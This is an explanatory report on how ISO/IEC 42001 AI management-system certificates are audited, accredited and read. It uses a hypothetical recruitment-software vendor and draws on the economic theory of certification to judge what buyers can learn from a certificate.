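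The standard therefore contains a temporary exception. For up to two years after the year of publication, auditors can count participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 information security audits in place of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Read literally, the exception lasts until the end of 2027.

Until then, someone can lead Larkfield's audit without having audited an AI management system. The exception applies only to audit experience, so the leader still needs the year of AI-related work, the 24 hours of training and the knowledge listed in the table. Much of what she learned from security audits will still apply, because the security and AI standards share a clause structure and she would examine internal audits, management reviews and corrective actions in much the same way.

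That experience would help her less with the AI system impact assessment, because a security auditor has had little practice in asking whether a company has thought of everyone its software might harm. The exception was probably unavoidable, since the alternative was to issue no accredited certificates until enough team leaders had qualified. But it means that the certificates issued so far may come from teams with little experience of the subject. A buyer who relies on one could ask Larkfield who led the audit and how many AI audits that person had done.

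### Certificates for auditors

Auditors can hold personal certificates, but only organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, as AIQI Consortium explains. A person who claims to be "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" usually means that she passed a training company's exam or holds a certificate from a body that certifies people. Such bodies can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024.

On 18 August 2026, UKAS, the British national accreditation body, accredited a certifier of AI auditors for the first time. PECB (2026), which sells both training and certification, announced that the accreditation covers its schemes for ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditors and lead implementers. TRECCERT had already announced accreditation for the same two kinds of certificate from ANAB, UKAS's American counterpart.

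UKAS accredited PECB to the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, although a new edition had come out in March. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17024 Transition Policy* (2026) gives bodies that certify people until 27 March 2029 to switch. The new edition includes requirements on the use of AI in certifying people, according to *Publication of the new international standards*, a notice from EA, the European association of accreditation bodies.

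PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* requires a lead auditor to score at least 70% on a three-hour multiple-choice exam and to have five years of professional experience, including two in AI management. It also requires 300 hours of audit work. At eight hours a day, that is 37.5 days, nearly four times the ten days that ISO/IEC 42006 accepts.

PECB asks for more experience than the rules for certification bodies do, but it checks audit hours against the candidate's application and CV, and its listed requirements don't include an observed audit. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a competent evaluator must watch an auditor conduct an audit before a certification body lets her work for it, and the certification body must observe her again from time to time.

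The personal certificate is decent evidence that its holder knows the standard and the audit procedure, and some evidence of experience. It is little evidence that she would notice when the tests in a validation report used the wrong population, or would press a client who gave evasive answers. Accreditation does not add that evidence, because UKAS assessed how PECB runs its schemes and did not examine each auditor. To renew after three years, a lead auditor needs 90 hours of relevant activity, which may include private study and conferences.

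A certificate from a training course shows even less, since it may prove only that someone attended for 24 hours. Under ISO/IEC 42006, trainees should be able to apply what they learned, but the standard does not prescribe an exam. A certification body can count courses and personal certificates as part of its evidence that an auditor is competent, but it must still do its own evaluation.

### Forty people and 8.5 auditor days

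The number of people involved in the AI life cycle determines how long an audit takes. Sensiba, an American accounting and audit firm, publishes a table of auditor days (one auditor working for one day) that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006.

| Company's role | 1–10 people | 11–15 | 16–25 | 26–45 | 46–65 | 66–85 | 86–125 | 126–175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI producer | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
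| AI developer, provider or user | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Several roles | 6.5 | 8 | 9.5 | 11.5 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17.5 |

The headcount includes data scientists and product managers, as well as people in risk management, compliance and IT support who affect the AI management system. Contractors count, and part-time work counts as a fraction. If Larkfield has 30 people who work on AI full time, 12 who spend half their time on it and 4 full-time contractors, its headcount is 30 + 6 + 4 = 40, regardless of how many salespeople it employs.

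Sensiba defines a producer as a company responsible for the full life cycle of products that use AI, from design to deployment. If that is Larkfield's only role, its 40 people fall into the 26–45 band and the audit takes 8.5 auditor days. If the same 40 people have several roles, perhaps because Larkfield also uses another company's AI in its own work, the audit takes 11.5 days, about 35% more. If the certifier classed Larkfield as only a developer, it would take six days. Larkfield would save money by having fewer roles, or a less demanding one, so an accurate audit time depends largely on how carefully the certifier checks what the company actually does. The certifier has to record the audit time and its justification, which an accreditation body can then inspect.

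The exact numbers rest on Sensiba. The original figures should be in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006, but ISO's free preview lists the annex and ends before it, and the full document costs 159 Swiss francs. Other sources support the general method. Headings in ISO's final draft refer to the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes and to factors for adjusting the time. NSAI, Ireland's national standards body, describes starting from the same headcount and then applying percentages for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive or high-risk uses, and reliance on third parties. Recruitment is a sensitive use, so Larkfield might well need more than the base figure. A hypothetical 20% adjustment would raise 8.5 days to 10.2.

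They are plausible compared with what practitioners report. Sigman puts stage 1 at one to two days and stage 2 at about one to three weeks, depending on scope, but does not give the number of auditors or how much of that time they spend with the client.

If the 8.5 days cover both stages, with two days for stage 1 and one for meetings and report-writing, 5.5 eight-hour days, or 44 hours, are left for gathering evidence. If the auditors spent half of that on clauses 4 to 10 and half on the controls, and all 38 controls of Annex A were in use, each control would get about 35 minutes. At a firm with several roles, the same split would give each control about 54 minutes, though there would be more to examine.

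In 35 minutes, an auditor can read a procedure, ask an engineer how she follows it and look at a few records. If he spends less time on minor controls, he could spend three or four hours on validation, enough to follow a couple of releases from test plan to approval and question whoever approved them. That is a reasonable check on whether a process exists and people use it. He would not have time to reconstruct how Larkfield assembled its training data or to review much of its code. He might be able to rerun one of Larkfield's fairness tests in a day if the company provided a working test set-up, but that would take nearly a fifth of his time for evidence.

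Bringing in a technical expert may not add time to an audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes technical experts from the audit duration, so an expert's day would be additional. But the times in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 apply to the audit team and any technical experts on site. Because ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives precedence to scheme-specific rules, the ISO/IEC 42006 rule seems to prevail, and an expert's day could then reduce the auditors' time. Time for evaluating how a client corrects its nonconformities is additional.

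Audit time also grows much more slowly than headcount. According to Sensiba's table, a producer with 175 AI staff needs 13 audit days, 2.6 times as many as one with ten, although it has 17.5 times the staff. Large companies repeat the same procedures across teams, so auditors don't need to examine work in proportion to headcount, but they still see a smaller share of it at a large developer than at a small one.

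### Models, source code and data

None of the clauses that NABCB reproduces requires auditors to test a model. Auditors must interview people, observe work and review records, but this list of methods is open-ended, so a certifier may also run tests. PECB's exam for lead auditors includes technical verification among the ways to collect evidence.

The auditors therefore depend heavily on Larkfield's own testing. If Larkfield measured fairness only on applicants from one country, a competent auditor could discover this by reading the test report. If someone had dropped the worst results, an auditor would find out only by luck, from an employee, or from a contradiction in the records. Auditors also have no agreed standard for some matters. For example, AIQI Consortium knows of no widely adopted standard that fully deals with how a model's performance drifts when a company retrains it. An auditor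 can ask whether Larkfield monitors drift, but has to judge how much is too much.

ISO notes that a company that wants its product examined can use its management-system certificate in a separate certification scheme for AI products, processes or services, which spares it from going through the same checks twice. The audit team must know the law on AI and judge whether the management system can keep Larkfield within it, but a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

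Larkfield may not want to show outsiders its source code or its applicants' data. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the company will withhold anything as confidential or sensitive, including source code, raw data and records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can audit the management system adequately without that material. If it can't, it must tell Larkfield that the audit will not take place until the two sides have arranged access. They can agree on safeguards, such as letting the auditors read code only on Larkfield's own computers.

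This is a reasonable rule for a management-system audit, since an auditor can often establish whether people review code without reading the code. Its weakness is that the clause does not define "adequately", and the certifier that has to apply the word will lose or at least delay its fee if it insists on access. Larkfield's auditors lack the powers of a notified body under the EU AI Act, so if a client denies them access, they can only refuse to continue. A certificate does not have to list what the client withheld, so a customer would have to ask.

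Auditors may also work remotely. The certifier must first analyse the risks, considering the client's sector and the competence of the people involved, and the audit report must state which parts were remote. A remote audit may miss little at a software company whose records are all online, but it is harder to observe how people work when they control what the auditor sees on screen.

### Consultancy, internal audits and outsourcing

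An auditor who had designed Larkfield's management system would be judging her own work. ISO/IEC 17021-1 therefore bans certification bodies from offering management-system consultancy at all. For clients seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that the ban covers advice on managing AI, information security, data protection and risk. For example, a certifier cannot act as Larkfield's external data protection officer or carry out its internal audits, even if the audits are called "inspections" or "assessments".

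Less direct links count too. If Larkfield took advice from a consultancy related to the certifier, the accepted remedy is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying it. The same period applies to an auditor who used to advise Larkfield. Neither certifiers nor consultants may suggest that hiring both makes certification faster or cheaper.

A certifier may still give Larkfield some help. Its staff may teach a public course if they give only generic information, but not a course for Larkfield alone. They may also visit before the audit to settle its scope and see whether Larkfield is ready, as long as they do not use the visit to shorten the audit. During the audit, they can point out that the impact assessment barely covers older applicants, but they cannot recommend a particular method or product to fix it.

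The ban protects the auditors' independence but makes them somewhat less useful, because they are not allowed to tell Larkfield how to fix the weaknesses they have just studied. Any treatment effect therefore has to come from the faults they report and from the company's own efforts.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows certifiers to outsource some of their work, though never to a management-system consultancy. ISO/IEC 42006 forbids all outsourcing for AI certificates, so Larkfield's certifier cannot pass the audit to another firm. It can hire freelance auditors under individual contracts, which do not count as outsourcing. Freelancers must disclose any past or present relationship with the client, and the certifier must evaluate their competence as it would an employee's.

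All these rules concern what a certifier may sell besides the audit. Larkfield still chooses and pays the certifier, and can switch to another. The certifier must examine its own finances and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, though this is hard to prove. It also needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover, against damage caused by failures to meet ISO/IEC 42001's organisational requirements. This is not product liability cover, so it is not meant to compensate an applicant whom Larkfield's software wrongly rejected.

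## Who accredits the certifiers, and what the public registers show

The rules on competence, sampling and independence bind only certifiers that want accreditation. An accreditation body must check whether a certifier follows them, and other accreditation bodies check that body's work.

### How an accreditation body assesses a certifier

An assessment starts with a clause-by-clause document review, like the one on the Indian checklist. The assessors then visit the certifier's office to see whether it follows its own procedures. They can check client files there to see, for example, whether the auditors it sent to a company like Larkfield had a year of AI-related work experience.

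An assessor also watches the certifier audit a client, which accreditation bodies call witnessing. Under the clauses that NABCB reproduces, certifiers must require their clients to accommodate these observers, so one might attend Larkfield's audit to assess the auditors rather than Larkfield. In September 2025 UKAS was carrying out witnessed assessments for its AI programme in Britain, the United States, China and India. Witnessing lets an outsider see how auditors question people, which files can't show. But the auditors know they are being watched, so it is probably better evidence of what they can do than of what they usually do.

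The public can also comment on applications for accreditation, at least in the United States. ANAB publishes a list of applicants and responds to every comment it receives within 30 days of an application. One applicant, ARES International Certification of Taiwan, applied for AI accreditation in November 2025.

Under ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, an accreditation cycle lasts at most five years, and visits should normally be no more than two years apart. If a certifier falls short, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, or limit it to fewer standards. A certifier could lose accreditation for AI management but keep it for information security, in which case Larkfield would need another accredited certifier to take over its certificate. APAC, the Asia-Pacific group of accreditation bodies, endorses common rules on sanctions, witnessing and certificate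 transfers (APAC, 2025).

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

Accreditation bodies assess one another's operations against ISO/IEC 17011. A body that passes can sign a mutual recognition arrangement, whose members treat one another's accreditations as equivalent to their own.

Until the end of 2025, IAF ran one such arrangement for certification and ILAC ran another for laboratories. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both organisations and began a single arrangement. Six regional groups still support the peer evaluations, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations*. Existing accreditations carried over. ANAB's *The Transition to Global ACI* gives 1 January 2029 or later as the expected end date for the old IAF and ILAC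 marks, so an old mark is no reason to doubt a certificate.

Peer evaluators have some reason to be lenient, since their own organisation will be evaluated in turn, but they also have reason to be strict, because one careless member devalues the mark for the others.

Accreditation bodies also gain recognition separately for each subject. APAC's list puts ISO/IEC 17011 at the top level, ISO/IEC 17021-1 at the third, ISO/IEC 42006 at the fourth and ISO/IEC 42001 at the fifth. An accreditation body's peers may have examined its work on management systems in general but not its AI programme. Recognition can come years after a standard is published. ISO published its anti-bribery standard in 2016, and IAF's *GA Resolutions* record that 24 accreditation bodies, including ANAB and UKAS, gained recognition for it between the 2024 and 2025 assemblies.

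Amazon Web Services (AWS) tells customers in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* that certificates from its certifier are valid in every country with a member of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF). That claim goes too far if it is read to mean that buyers and regulators there must accept the certificates, because the IAF arrangement only commits accreditation bodies to recognise one another's work.

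### The first accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001

ANAB opened its accreditation programme in January 2024, a month after ISO and IEC published the standard. ANSI, ANAB's parent institute, reported 15 applicants in its post *ISO/IEC 42001*, a few of them close to finishing. Schellman was the first to be accredited, which it announced on 24 September (Schellman, 2024).

The Dutch accreditation body, RvA, ran a pilot with three certifiers, which split the development costs equally. Certifiers that joined in the two years after the pilot would pay €1,750 each, according to RvA's *Pilot for accreditation of certification of AI management systems under ISO 42001* (2024). BSI (2024), the certification business of the British standards body, announced its Dutch accreditation on 9 December. RvA's *Our customer awareness* dates the first two accreditations to January 2025, so BSI may have announced the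 decision before it formally took effect. RvA has also accredited DNV, another large certifier.

UKAS took longer. In September 2025 its first group of seven certifiers, including BSI, LRQA and Schellman, was close to completion, and a second group of 12 was under way. BSI (2025) announced on 17 November that it was the first to obtain UKAS accreditation. CEPA's commentary puts this in January 2026, but BSI's dated announcement is better evidence. The pilot has since ended, and UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* invites further applications.

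By then certifiers had begun to get accredited by more than one body. BSI (2026) added accreditation from ANAB in March, two weeks after the German certifier DQS had announced its own. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) reported in July that Accredia, Italy's accreditation body, had accredited the company. A second or third accreditation helps a certifier sell in more countries. A buyer also learns a little more about the certifier, because another set of assessors has examined it, but Larkfield doesn't get an additional audit.

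India's scheme is harder to judge from outside. NABCB's April 2026 checklist shows that it has a procedure for assessing AI certifiers, but the checklist is a blank form, so it doesn't show how many have passed.

### Companies certified before ISO/IEC 42006

Several of the best-known certificates are older than the standard for AI certifiers, which came out in July 2025. AWS announced its certification in November 2024. Google Cloud's head of risk and compliance, Manfra (2024), announced its certification on 18 December. Anthropic obtained its certificate from Schellman in January 2025. Microsoft received its certificate in March, according to Bell's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2025).

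At that time, the certifiers were accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which requires each certifier to define the competence its auditors need for each type of management system. Each certifier therefore wrote its own criteria for auditors' competence in AI, and its accreditation body decided whether those criteria were good enough. The final standard's minimums for experience and training were not yet in force.

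Accreditation bodies have used different rules to accredit certifiers. According to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), the Standards Council of Canada accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, using the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then began moving it to the final text. The council had also learned from an earlier pilot that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general and that higher-risk uses need an additional scheme with testable criteria. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 and ANAB's own Accreditation Rule 59 among the requirements. Schellman's 2024 announcement mentions no AI-specific rule for certifiers.

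The early audits were not necessarily worse, since Schellman may well have used auditors who exceeded the later minimum, but a customer cannot tell from the certificate whether it did. The difference should disappear as companies recertify, which AWS is due to do in late 2027. Patil reports in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* that the audit took place in November 2025 and had no findings. This is only mildly good news, because a surveillance audit does not have to cover much.

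### Unaccredited certificates

A certifier usually has to perform some audits before it can be accredited, because the assessors need to witness them. Its first clients may therefore receive unaccredited certificates. A-LIGN, an American certifier, issued its first ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Synthesia in September 2024. When ANAB later accredited A-LIGN, the firm announced that Synthesia and its other clients would now have accredited certification. The accreditation meant that ANAB had examined A-LIGN and was satisfied with it, but it did not make Synthesia any safer.

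Other certifiers never seek accreditation, or seek it and fail. A certifier can also display the logo of an accreditation body that has never gone through peer evaluation, which looks much like a peer-evaluated body's logo to a buyer who does not recognise the name. Certificates are also forged, often enough that IAF wrote guidance on counterfeits in 2025.

Accredited firms warn about their unaccredited competitors. When BSI announced its UKAS accreditation, it raised the prospect of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Sartoretto quotes Jose Costa of MHM Advisory cautioning against cheap, non-accredited offers. Both firms sell the alternative, and neither gives figures on how many unaccredited certifiers exist or evidence that their audits miss more problems.

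### How many certificates there are

The accreditations described so far add up to seven certifiers under five accreditation bodies: ANAB, RvA, UKAS, Accredia and the Standards Council of Canada. This count is a minimum, and adding up applicants would not improve it, because the same firms apply in several countries.

The number of certificates is even less certain. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for such counts, but *ISO Survey 2024*, a summary by the certification firm GlobalSTD, lists 16 standards that do not include ISO/IEC 42001. At least three companies, AWS, Google Cloud and Synthesia, had ISO/IEC 42001 certificates by the end of 2024. For comparison, the summary lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, covering 179,877 sites.

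Even the figures for older standards are poor guides to growth. The count for ISO/IEC 27001 rose from 47,291 in 2023 to 96,709 in 2024, and the count for workplace safety nearly tripled. This doesn't mean companies' interest in security doubled, because the 2024 figures come from a database called CertSearch, while earlier surveys relied on reports from certifiers. Important certifiers sometimes did not take part in those surveys, as Mesopartner points out.

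IAF created CertSearch to let anyone check an accredited management-system certificate, and made uploading compulsory through a rule known as Mandatory Document 28. Johnston (2025), whose company runs the database, reports in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* that the rule brought in more than 2.5 million certifications. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, takes a different view of the duty in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*. It allows certifiers to publish a client's certificate data without a specific request only outside security-critical areas, and only if the client has agreed in its contract. A German company may therefore hold a valid certificate that does not appear in CertSearch, which also excludes unaccredited certificates by design.

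Lists in the press are no substitute for the public registers. CEPA lists OpenAI as certified to ISO/IEC 42001. But OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows certification to the security and privacy standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 and has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* does not mention ISO/IEC 42001 either. OpenAI would have little reason to hide a certificate that its competitors advertise, so CEPA is probably mistaken.

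Interest in the standard is much easier to find than certificates. In a BSI survey of business leaders, 26% said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, but these organisations may never ask for an audit.

### Reading a certificate

ISO/IEC 17021-1 prescribes most of what a certificate must contain: the client's name and location, the dates, a unique code, the standard and its edition, the scope, and the certifier's name, address and mark. ISO/IEC 42006 adds a signature, the version of the statement of applicability, and a statement that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

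Automation Anywhere, a Californian company that sells office automation software, has published its two-page certificate. The entries below come from A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025).

| Entry | What it contains | What a buyer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Holder and site | Automation Anywhere, Inc., at its San Jose headquarters | No other office appears |
| Scope | All AI-based automation products and platforms delivered to customers, hosted in cloud accounts the company manages | Broad, but a copy on a customer's own servers may fall outside |
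| Models | The company's own, plus outside models reached through Microsoft, Google and Amazon services | It covers how the company manages these models, not how their makers do |
| Roles | AI provider and AI user | AI producer is not among them |
| Statement of applicability | Version 1.2, 4 June 2025 | This is the version to ask for |
| Dates | Certified 21 October 2025, expires 21 October 2028 | It stays valid only if the surveillance audits go well |
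| Issuer | A-LIGN, with the name of the executive who authorised it | A buyer can confirm the certificate by contacting A-LIGN |

The scope is unusually informative because it names product lines and the departments involved. The roles are puzzling, though, because the scope includes "custom homegrown models" and product design and development. That sounds like the work of an AI producer, the role with the longest basic audit time in Sensiba's table. There may be a good explanation, which a buyer could ask for. The certificate also lists some departments, including senior management and legal, as "restricted inclusions" with no explanation of the restriction.

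The opening line cites "ISO/IEC 170201-1", a standard that does not exist. A-LIGN obviously meant ISO/IEC 17021-1. The error is harmless, but it is in the line that gives the basis for the certification decision. The small print refers to an accreditation mark without naming the accreditation body, so a reader has to identify the body from the mark or ask.

The certificate leaves out much of what a careful buyer wants to know, including the controls that Automation Anywhere excluded, any nonconformities, the length of the audit and the auditors' names. The standards do not require A-LIGN to include these details.

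A short scope statement can leave unclear whether a certificate covers the AI in a company's products or only the company's own use of AI. LL-C's *Certificate* (2026) for Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, covers the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes. That describes how Auditdata's staff work with AI, so a customer who wanted assurance about an AI feature in one of the company's products would have to ask whether the scope includes it.

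A buyer checking which AWS services are covered by its AI certificate can easily look at the wrong list. AWS's November 2024 announcement named four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Patil directs readers to another AWS page, *ISO and CSA STAR Certified*, for a full list of services with ISO certification. That page lists well over a hundred services, including Rekognition, which analyses images and faces, but it covers AWS's other ISO certificates and does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. Rekognition's inclusion there is therefore not evidence that the AI certificate covers it, and a buyer can confirm that only by checking the certificate itself.

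### What a certified company may say

Larkfield's contract with an accredited certifier must forbid misleading statements about the certificate. The rules allow Larkfield to advertise that its management system is certified, but not to suggest that its software is certified.

| What Larkfield does | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Writes "Our AI management system for applicant ranking is certified to ISO/IEC 42001" and names the certifier | Yes |
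| Sends customers a leaflet with the software, giving its own name, the type of management system, the standard and the certifier | Yes, if nothing implies a certified product |
| Advertises "ISO/IEC 42001-certified ranking software" | No |
| Puts the certifier's mark on the software's login screen | No, because users would take it as a mark of product conformity |
| Prints "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" in a brochure for its interview chatbot, which is outside the scope | No |
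| Keeps the claim on its website after the certifier withdraws the certificate | No |

The certifier has to act on violations. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicise the offence or go to court. Each step would target a paying client, which may be one reason loose wording persists.

Large companies use loose wording. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* describes its Cloud Platform, Workspace and Gemini app as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant", and Bell writes that Microsoft 365 Copilot has attained the certification. Taken literally, both statements are about certified products. ANSI confirms that products cannot be certified to the standard. A generous reader will understand that these products fall within the scope of a certified management system, but an ordinary customer will probably conclude that someone tested Gemini or Copilot and passed it.

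Certifiers can be far more cautious when their own liability is at stake. EY CertifyPoint says on a certificate for Google's quality management that it examined only samples, and it disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation. That disclaimer is also relevant to buyers reading a press release about ISO/IEC 42001, although the certificate is for a different standard.

### How a buyer can check a certificate

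Most of the checks cost nothing, and a buyer can do them before signing a contract.

1. Get the certificate itself. A badge or a press release is not enough. AWS customers can download theirs from the management console, and Anthropic takes requests for compliance documents through its Trust Portal.
2. Compare the scope with the purchase. The legal entity, the service and the site should all match. Anthropic, for example, lists its ISO/IEC 42001 certification on a page about its commercial products and refers users of its consumer plans to another page.
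3. Ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid. An accredited certifier must give its status, scope and location on request, except in rare cases where the client has asked for confidentiality. Use contact details from the certifier's own website, in case the certificate is a forgery.
4. Look up the certifier in the accreditation body's directory, and make sure that the entry includes ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 27001 alone does not count.
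5. Check that the accreditation body belongs to the mutual recognition arrangement. An impressive name and a logo prove nothing.
6. Search CertSearch. IAF offers free verifications and alerts if a certificate expires or if the certifier suspends or withdraws it. If the search finds nothing, go back to the certifier before drawing a conclusion.
7. Ask the vendor for the statement of applicability in the version that the certificate cites, and for the date and result of the last audit. If the certificate dates from before July 2025, ask whether the certifier has since audited the company under ISO/IEC 42006.

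A vendor may refuse the last request because the statement of applicability is usually confidential. Larkfield could still offer to show it under a non-disclosure agreement, or at least tell the buyer which controls it left out and why. If it does neither, the buyer knows that an auditor accepted Larkfield's choice of controls but not which controls it chose.

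## What economic theory predicts about certificates

A buyer who has checked Larkfield's certificate knows that it is genuine and current. How much it should raise her opinion of Larkfield depends on how easily a careless vendor could have obtained the same certificate, and on what the certifier stood to gain by being strict. Economists have modelled both questions since the 1970s. Their models show which conditions must hold for buyers to learn anything from a certificate, but they can't show what AI certifiers do in practice.

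### Quality that buyers cannot see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers will pay 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so no cars are sold.

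Larkfield's market has a milder form of the problem. Testing for bias costs money, and employers who cannot see the testing will not pay extra for it, so a careful vendor has a reason to stop testing. A total collapse is unlikely because employers can run pilots and ask for references. But a pilot with 50 applicants shows whether the software is convenient and rarely shows whether it ranks women fairly across thousands of applications. The remedies Akerlof names include guarantees, brand names, licences and certification.

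### When a signal informs

Certification works as a remedy only if careless vendors don't buy it too. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) made this point about education. Its critical assumption is that the signal costs less for more productive people. In Spence's example, an employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with education level y* and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs productive workers y*/2 and the others y*. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the productive workers reach it, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. If y* is below 1, everyone reaches it and the employer learns nothing. Education makes nobody more productive in this example, so the whole difference between the groups is a selection effect.

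A careless vendor can write "aligned with ISO/IEC 42001" on its website as easily as a careful one, so theory predicts that both will do so unless the careless vendor fears punishment. Punishment is unlikely because the phrase is so vague.

An audit can cost a careful vendor much less than a careless one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate brings in €100,000 of extra profit. The careful vendor spends €60,000 to get it, while the careless one would have to spend €140,000 because it has no testing to show the auditor and would need to set some up. Only the careful vendor will apply. If a lenient auditor accepts a well-written procedure in place of the testing, the careless vendor's cost might fall to €80,000, and both will apply.

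If large employers insisted on certificates and the extra profit rose to €200,000, both vendors would apply even to a strict auditor, who would make the careless one build its testing first. Buyers could then no longer use the certificate to tell the two vendors apart, but the careless vendor would have improved. With a lenient auditor, buyers still couldn't tell them apart, and the careless vendor would not have improved.

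Spence's condition concerns costs, but the benefits of a certificate can also differ between vendors. Anderson points out in *Why Information Security is Hard* that a security certificate might make a court less willing to order a vendor to disclose its technical documents. That protection would be worth most to a vendor that expects to be sued. In *Certification and Evaluation*, Anderson and Fuloria use Spence's theory of signalling costs to explain the results of a study, covered later, of the website privacy seal TRUSTe.

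### From pass rates to probabilities

The figures in this example are invented. Of 1,000 vendors, 500 are careful and 500 are careless. 80% of the careful vendors and 40% of the careless ones get certificates, so 400 careful and 200 careless vendors are certified.

P(careful, given a certificate) = 400 / (400 + 200) = 2/3

Among the vendors without a certificate, 100 are careful and 300 are careless.

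P(careful, given no certificate) = 100 / (100 + 300) = 1/4

A buyer who knew nothing else would put Larkfield's chance of being careful at one half. A certificate should raise her estimate to two thirds, and the absence of one should lower it to one quarter. The table repeats the calculation for a more lenient audit and for a self-declaration that nearly everyone makes.

| | Careful vendors that have it | Careless vendors that have it | Chance that a vendor with it is careful | Chance that a vendor without it is careful |
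|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter audit | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Lenient audit | 80% | 75% | 52% | 44% |
| Self-declaration | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A buyer learns almost nothing from a certificate issued under the lenient audit, even though a quarter of careless vendors don't get one. How much a buyer learns depends on the ratio between the rates at which careful and careless vendors are certified. A ratio of 80 to 40 doubles the odds that a certified vendor is careful, whatever the odds were before. In a market where only 10% of vendors are careful, doubling the odds raises the chance from 10% to just 18%, so Larkfield would probably be careless even if it had the stricter certificate.

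The 40% is the share of careless vendors that both apply and pass. Suppose every careful vendor applies, half of the careless ones do, and the auditor passes 80% of applicants of either kind. The certification rates are again 80% for careful vendors and 40% for careless ones, even though the auditor cannot tell them apart. The certificate is informative only because careless vendors apply less often. If certification were compulsory, 80% of each kind would pass, and the certificate would no longer help buyers distinguish them.

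### Certifiers that live on their clients' fees

*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies certifiers that learn what sellers know about their own quality and choose how much to publish. In a class of such markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

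Another invented example shows how a certifier can earn more by disclosing less. Suppose vendors' software varies in value to buyers, spread evenly from €0 to €100,000, and audits cost the certifier nothing. If the certifier publishes exact values, it earns the most by charging €25,000. Vendors whose software is worth over €50,000 pay the fee, the others sell uncertified at their average value of €25,000, and the certifier earns €12,500 for each vendor in the market. Now suppose the certifier passes everyone and publishes no details, and buyers assume that uncertified software is worthless. Every vendor will then pay up to €50,000, the average value, for a certificate. The certifier can earn €50,000 per vendor, four times as much, while buyers learn nothing about the software's value.

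As in Lizzeri's model of a monopoly certifier, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reports a pass without the auditors' findings. This is weak evidence for the model, because ISO's rules prescribe most of the certificate's contents and the certification market is not a monopoly. Lizzeri also found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they learn about quality, but certificates such as Automation Anywhere's still omit any nonconformities the auditors found.

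A certifier can also lie. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, counts ISO registrars among the certifiers his model describes. The certifier may offer a vendor a top rating in return for a bribe. Buyers discover the true quality after they buy, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier stays honest if

δ/(1 − δ) × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

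Here p is the fee and c is the cost of an audit, on a scale where the best product is worth 1. The certifier weights next period's income by δ relative to this period's, and λ is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the certifier. The left side is the future profit from honesty, and the right side is the largest bribe a vendor would pay.

If the fee is €25,000, audits cost the certifier nothing and it receives the full value of any bribe, the largest bribe is €75,000 and an honest certifier earns €12,500 per vendor. To outweigh the bribe, future business must be worth at least six vendors' income, so δ must be at least 6/7 (about 0.86). If two certifiers share the market equally, each expects half the income, and the threshold rises to 12/13 (about 0.92). Strausz concludes that honest certification needs fees well above cost and is easiest for a monopolist. Bribes can also take the form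 of further business. He cites the lucrative extra work that the auditor Arthur Andersen allegedly received from Enron, and in AI certification a renewed contract could serve the same purpose.

The theory's weak point for AI is its assumption that buyers discover when a certificate is false. An employer may use Larkfield's software for years without learning that it ranks older applicants too low. If buyers discovered only one false certificate in ten, the certifier's future business would have to be worth the income from 60 vendors to keep it honest.

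Strausz's model also casts doubt on the ban on consultancy by certifiers. He argues that a similar American rule for accountants, part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, could increase the danger of capture because it reduces the future income that a dishonest firm would lose. But the ban also removes a convenient way to disguise a bribe, and the model alone does not show which effect is larger.

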